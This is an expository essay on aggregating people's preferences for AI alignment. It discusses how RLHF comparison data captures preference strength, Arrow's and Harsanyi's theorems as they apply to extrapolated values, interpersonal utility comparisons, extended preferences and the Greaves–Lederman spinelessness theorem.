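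One comparison per person still can't show how unequally a response treats people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Total welfare is the same, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. Single comparisons can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between the two responses from one evenly divided by strong preferences, since both split the vote equally. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of weights, because they show which opinions the same people hold. One comparison per person is also enough if it records whether the preference is strong or weak.

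Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also help. Suppose three responses all tie in pairwise votes, and two of them are near-copies. If the same people like both copies, the copies will split those people's votes when all three appear together, and each copy will get about a quarter of the first choices. If the appeal of each response is instead independent of the others, each of the three will get about a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such correlations in people's preferences but best-of-three choices can.

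Developers could also record how long people take to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. Evidence accumulates faster when the preference is strong, so quick answers suggest strong preferences. The paper gives a method for recovering the population's average preference from anonymous choices and response times, even if the developer doesn't know where the boundary is. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so a cautious person, who answers slowly, could look indifferent. Standard datasets don't yet include response times, although recording them would take little effort.

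### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) needs no extra information from raters but makes a stronger assumption about how people differ. It assumes that individual departures from the average utility are symmetric, meaning each is as likely as its exact opposite. The median person then prefers whichever of two responses has the higher average utility, and the majority does too because it sides with the median person.

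Their method searches for the scores whose ordering agrees with as many recorded choices as possible, and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. They show that when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the standard fit instead gives the most weight to people whose choices are least predictable, and almost none to people with very strong preferences.

The method was tested on simulated people modelled on real users, without requiring the simulated preferences to be symmetric. Its fitted scores disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for standard RLHF.

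The symmetry assumption excludes the cases in which intensity matters most. In an example similar to one that Aouad and colleagues use against standard RLHF, 70% of people prefer x by 1 unit and 30% prefer y by 10 units. Someone who prefers a response by 1 unit chooses it 73% of the time. On average y is better by 2.3 units, but x gets 51% of the votes, and the sign estimator would also choose x. If the minority preferred y even more strongly, the vote would hardly change, because nearly all of them already choose y.

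### Idealized people who never err

If reflection removes people's mistakes, it also removes the evidence those mistakes give about how strong their preferences are. In Gölz and colleagues' model, this corresponds to letting β grow without limit, which makes even the best guarantee worthless. Idealized people's comparisons between futures could therefore reveal less about total welfare than present raters' comparisons do, even though idealized people would know better what they want.

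Welfare can be lost even when everyone's full ranking is known. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, when people never err and there are m alternatives, even a rule that uses chance has a distortion at least proportional to √m. This holds even when each person's utilities are put on a standard scale. For rules that don't use chance, the distortion is at least proportional to m², and for the Borda count it is infinite. These results would give no useful guarantee for an AI system choosing among a vast number of possible futures.

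Designers might use the spread in each person's extrapolated results as a substitute for noise, but how often a preference appears may be a poor measure of how strong it is. If Fred prefers future x to y in 55 of 100 extrapolations, the choice may be close. But he might instead care passionately about x in those 55 and about y in the other 45, depending on which arguments he heard first.

Asking idealized people about gambles would be better than asking only for rankings. Suppose Ann ranks A first, B second and C last, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. On her own scale, B is then 90% of the way from C to A. Designers could set everyone's worst future at 0 and best at 1, but this would count someone with little at stake as much as someone with a great deal at stake.

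If the idealization procedure produced comparable utilities directly, none of this loss would occur. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider an AI system that makes many decisions. They show that when utilities are weighted sums of features, a single list of numbers summarizes all of the system's effects on people, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. Finding the highest total welfare is then a standard linear optimization problem, to which designers can add limits on how much any person or group may be harmed. Designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's utility.

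## Comparing strength of preference between idealized people

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If an idealization procedure gave each person a utility for every future, the theorem would not apply as Arrow stated it. In the LessWrong post *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog (2011) proposed this as a way for CEV to avoid the theorem.

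In the post, lukeprog imagined an AI system that had extrapolated everyone's values in a simulation where people's beliefs had converged but their preferences had not. lukeprog wanted the system's utility function to have no dictator, to give the same decision whenever the choices are the same, and to satisfy unanimity and IIA. lukeprog interpreted Arrow's theorem as showing that this requires cardinal preferences, which show how much better one option is than another. Some economists had doubted that preferences could be cardinal because utility has no natural unit. lukeprog replied that neuroscientists had found one, the number of action potentials (electrical pulses in a neuron) per second.

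Several commenters objected. Kaj Sotala suspected that the neuroscience was oversimplified. Scott Alexander worried that firing rates measure something like wanting, whereas CEV should use something closer to approving. Wei Dai's objection applies even if the neuroscience is right. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the person's preferences unchanged. A brain may happen to use one particular scale, but Wei Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to let that decide how much the person counts. Another commenter, roystgnr, pointed out that someone able to modify their own mind could multiply their utilities by 100. This would not change their own decisions, but it would give them far more influence on any sum of people's utilities.

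lukeprog answered Wei Dai that combining people's utility functions was an unsolved problem outside the scope of the post, which was about Arrow's theorem. But the two problems are closely connected.

### Utilities without a common scale

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains when utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses this lack of comparability as a requirement that the collective ranking stay the same if anyone's utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, even when those numbers differ between people. With cardinal utilities, IIA requires that the collective ranking of x and y depend only on the utilities people assign to x and y.

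Suppose Ann values x at 10 and y at 6 in one profile, and x at 3 and y at 2 in another. Dividing her first utilities by 4 and adding ½ gives 3 and 2. Rescaling cannot affect the collective ranking, and IIA makes her utilities for other options irrelevant to how the rule ranks x and y, so the rule must treat a gap of 4 the same as a gap of 1. The same reasoning applies to everyone who ranks x and y the same way in both profiles. The rule can therefore use only information about who prefers x to y, and Arrow's theorem applies.

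An example with two people and three alternatives shows how the two requirements conflict.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's utilities | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 2's utilities | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain total | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Total after rescaling each person from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| The same, if person 2 values c at 50 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The plain total ranks b above a. Doubling person 1's utilities does not change that person's preferences, but it puts a ahead by 20 to 17. The plain total therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units, even though it satisfies IIA.

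Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 removes that dependence, and b then beats a by 1.6 to 1.0. If person 2's utility for c rises to 50, b falls to 0.1 on person 2's new scale, and a beats b by 1.0 to 0.7. Nobody's original utilities for a or b changed, so the rescaled total violates IIA.

This violation may not be a fault. Without a common scale, person 2's utilities of 0, 5 and 50 mean the same as 0, 0.5 and 5, so we could equally say that c stayed where it was and person 2 came to care much less about the choice between a and b. Maskin argued similarly for weakening IIA, but here the third alternative gives more exact evidence because the utilities measure the size of each gap.

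A more serious difficulty is that there are many ways to rescale. Instead of setting everyone's best alternative at 1, designers could set the worst at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. If person 2 values c at 14, the 0-to-1 scale puts a above b by 1.00 to 0.96, while the other scale puts b above a by 0.64 to 0.63. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman list these and other options. In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), they object that picking one without an argument would be arbitrary, and that the 0-to-1 scale depends on which alternatives count as possible. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects on moral grounds. If one person is content with cheap food and another only with caviar, the 0-to-1 scale treats them as equally well off when each has what they want, which may be unfair to the person with modest tastes.

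Incomplete comparability between people is enough to escape the impossibility. If *levels* of welfare are comparable, a rule can rank futures by how well off the worst-off person is. If *gains and losses* are comparable, a rule can add them up. Even a shared *zero point* is enough, because a rule can rank futures by how many people fall below it and break ties with one fixed person's ranking. Each of these rules satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but designers would still need to justify the comparisons.

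### Harsanyi's theorem and its open weights

The LessWrong user Qiaochu_Yuan, commenting on the post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), suggested that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. The theorem, which Harsanyi published in 1955, assumes that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. As Mongin (1994) explains in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

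The reasoning is short. Two gambles that give each person the same expected utility leave everyone indifferent, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the list of individual utilities. Now consider a fair coin toss between two futures. Each person's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two futures, and so is the group's. The same holds for any other odds. The only formulas that always turn averages into averages like this are weighted sums plus a constant. (A stronger unanimity condition excludes negative weights.)

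*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, also a forum post, argues that an AI system that maximizes anything else risks making a choice that everyone dislikes. Suppose a system maximizes the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. It can give Ann and Bob a utility of 4 each, or toss a coin and give one of them 10 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, since it is worth 5 to each of them on average. The system gives them 4 each, because after the toss somebody always has 0.

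A commenter on the post challenged the assumption that the group must satisfy the axioms. Suppose one agent cares only about turning 90% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants the same amount turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI system that must leave neither worse off than if they fought has to prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. But a weighted sum of their utilities can never rank a gamble above all of its possible results. One reply was that the agents could toss the coin first and then build a system that maximizes the winner's utility. The commenter answered that such a system would carry out the result of a fair procedure without itself preferring fair procedures. This is a good reason to doubt that idealized people would want their collective preferences to satisfy Harsanyi's axioms, even if their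 individual preferences did.

Even if we accept all the assumptions, Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In the table's original profile, suppose one unit of person 2's utility counts for w units of person 1's. Then a is worth 10 and b is worth 6 + 5w, so b is better if w is more than 0.8 and a is better if w is less.

The theorem also doesn't determine how the weights should change when people's preferences change. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that theorists usually present it for a single profile of preferences. Rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1 sets w at 2 when person 2 values c at 5, and at 0.2 when person 2 values c at 50. Rescaling produces a weighted sum in both cases, so it is consistent with the theorem even though it violates IIA. Mongin proved a version that covers many profiles, but Greaves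 and Lederman point out that such versions rely on a condition similar to IIA.

Sen thought Harsanyi had proved only a fact about how to represent preferences, with little ethical importance. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles, and it is disputed whether they also measure how good each result is for the person. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen by starting from an independent utilitarian ranking, which compares riskless options by their total utility. They show that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must rank options by a weighted variant of that total. Their result strengthens the theorem's connection with utilitarianism, but it assumes that the utilities can be meaningfully added.

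### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi also suggested that the comparisons could come from people's preferences between being one person in one situation and being a different person in another. Philosophers call these *extended preferences*. Someone who would rather be Queen Victoria than an average Roman slave has ranked the lives of two different people. If that person also has preferences among gambles over whose life to lead, the usual method for deriving utilities puts everyone's life on one scale.

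One person's scale cannot settle the matter for everybody, but Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences must ultimately be the same. The philosopher John Broome disagrees, and *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) examines two arguments for Harsanyi's claim.

The first argument is that if two people have different preferences, something must explain the difference, such as their education. If the descriptions of the lives they are comparing include that education, it may seem that they have nothing left to disagree about. Broome replies that a cause still affects the person making the comparison, even when it is included in the description. He would rather be an academic than a financial adviser, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He realizes that he would value knowledge less if he were an adviser, but he compares the two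 lives using the values he has now. He would expect an adviser to have the opposite preference about the same two lives.

The second argument has a more limited conclusion, that *rational and well-informed* people would have the same extended preferences. Broome finds this implausible too. He doubts that either he or the adviser is irrational or lacks information. They weigh knowledge and wealth differently, and he thinks no objective scale completely ranks amounts of one against amounts of the other. He accepts that people's well-being can be compared, but thinks the comparison must be based on something other than preferences.

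### The spinelessness theorem

If informed people's extended preferences differ, we need a way to combine them. Greaves and Lederman study rules that turn everyone's extended preferences into one ranking of lives by well-being. They assume the preferences are already rational, so their subject is close to idealized values.

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, recommended applying the Pareto rule to extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman object that this would leave almost all lives unranked. If even one informed person thought education was harmful, the rule could not rank a life with more education above an otherwise similar life with less.

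They prove that many other rules have the same defect. Their theorem assumes unanimity, IIA, the trivial condition that every life is at least as good as itself, and three less familiar conditions.

- *Quasi-transitivity.* If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. The relation "equally good" need not be transitive, and the ranking may have gaps.
- *Sufficient diversity.* Within some set of lives, people may rank any four in any way, whatever rankings the others hold.
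- *Anonymity.* The rule treats people alike. It may give Annie's opinion extra weight when it compares possible lives of Annie's, but only if it does the same for Ben and his possible lives.

Any rule that meets these conditions gives everyone a veto over every pair of lives in the set. If one person would rather be the slave than Queen Victoria, the rule cannot rank Victoria as better off than the slave. Greaves and Lederman call such a rule *spineless*.

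The proof uses Weymark's theorem that a rule of this kind has exactly one oligarchy, whose members each have a veto. If the oligarchy excluded someone, swapping that person with a member would, by anonymity, produce a second oligarchy, so it must include everyone. Letting people report utilities instead of rankings does not help, because Sen's argument shows that the extra information is useless under IIA.

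Greaves and Lederman consider three ways to avoid the result.

One could deny *sufficient diversity* by including every extended preference that it would be rational to have, whether or not anyone has it, so that there is only one profile. But if rationality requires only consistency, the reverse of each rational ranking is also rational, and a rule would have no basis for ranking either of two people's lives above the other. Alternatively, the rule might cover only the preferences that people actually have. Greaves and Lederman reply, much as Sen did to Samuelson, that the rules for different possible worlds together make up one master rule with a wide domain. They add that any good reason for a condition such as unanimity applies in every possible world, so the master rule must satisfy that condition too.

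One escape is to deny that the ranking is quasi-transitive while still ruling out cycles. Then x could be better than y, and y better than z, without x being better than z. The known impossibility theorems for such rankings also require neutrality between alternatives, which is doubtful here because a rule might reasonably treat Annie's opinions about her own possible lives as special. This escape may therefore work, but Greaves and Lederman find the resulting idea of "better" too strange to be attractive.

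They recommend giving up IIA because they know of no positive argument for it in this setting. IIA is usually defended as discouraging voters from misreporting their preferences, but that is irrelevant when the question is what people's preferences imply and nobody submits a report.

Greaves and Lederman do not have a finished replacement. The Borda count avoids the theorem, but it gives weight to a life's position in each person's ranking. Anyone willing to rely on positions could compare people by how highly each ranks their own situation, without using extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a version of the Kemeny rule that takes and returns utilities.

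Adler independently published an analysis that covers much of the same ground. The most damaging criticism comes from Greaves and Lederman themselves, who argue in a companion paper, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), that extended preferences are coherent but a poor foundation for comparing well-being, even if the aggregation problem can be solved. They think any such theory must override people's preferences about their own lives, leave far too many lives unranked, or accept an odd and circular-looking connection between preferences and what is good for people.

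### Whether reflection would settle the comparisons

The spinelessness theorem applies unchanged to idealized preferences, but it gives no new reason to accept IIA. Designers who reject IIA when combining people's rankings of futures can reject it here too.

Extended preferences may also measure the wrong thing. Greaves and Lederman explain that a theory of well-being has to set aside preferences that are not about the person's own life, such as a donor's wish to help strangers. Idealized orderings include those preferences. Someone who wants nobody to eat meat may live comfortably among meat-eaters, so a scale of well-being would record little loss to that person, however strongly they objected. Designers would have to decide whether to weigh a moral conviction by its effect on the person's life, by its strength, or not at all.

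Reflection would probably resolve some disagreements about how much different people have at stake. A person who has never been in severe pain may underestimate how bad it is, and learning more could correct that. The disagreement between Broome and the financial adviser is harder to resolve because neither is missing a fact. An idealization procedure that allowed people's basic values to change might still lead them to agree, especially if people had "grown up farther together". But if the procedure reached agreement by ruling out one person's values as unreasonable, the result would depend on the designers' own view of a good life.

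If reflection doesn't bring agreement, people need a rule for combining their opinions about the weights. Suppose person 1 thinks a unit of person 2's utility is worth 0.5 units of person 1's, and person 2 thinks it is worth 1.5. The average is 1, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so b beats a. But they could instead say how many of person 2's units equal one of person 1's. Their answers would be 2 and ⅔, which average 1⅓. One of person 2's units is then worth 0.75 of person 1's, which is below the threshold, so a beats b. Multiplying the two answers and taking the square root avoids this inconsistency, but somebody has to choose that method.

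With more people, the opinions can conflict much as votes do in a majority cycle. Let three judges compare Ann, Bob and Carol.

| | Value of Ann's unit in Bob's units | Value of Bob's unit in Carol's units | Value of Ann's unit in Carol's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4 | ½ | 2 |
| Judge 2 | ½ | 4 | 2 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Although each judge is consistent, the medians are not. They imply that Ann's unit is equal to Bob's and Bob's is equal to Carol's, but also that Ann's is worth twice as much as Carol's.

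Disagreement about the weights matters less when the choice is not close. In the choice between a and b, everyone who puts w above 0.8 agrees on the verdict, whether they set w at 0.9 or 9. Designers could act on comparisons that come out the same way for every weight that idealized people consider reasonable, and leave the rest undecided. But under a strict version of this policy, one person with extreme views about the weights could block a verdict, which is the veto that Greaves and Lederman wanted to avoid.

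Designers could also rescale everyone's utilities in the same way to give people equal influence, rather than to discover the correct weights. Elections similarly give one vote each to people who care about the result and people who hardly do. The objection that the scale measures well-being badly would no longer apply, because the scale would not be meant to measure well-being. Designers would still have to choose a rescaling method and defend it as fair, and different methods can rank a and b in opposite orders.
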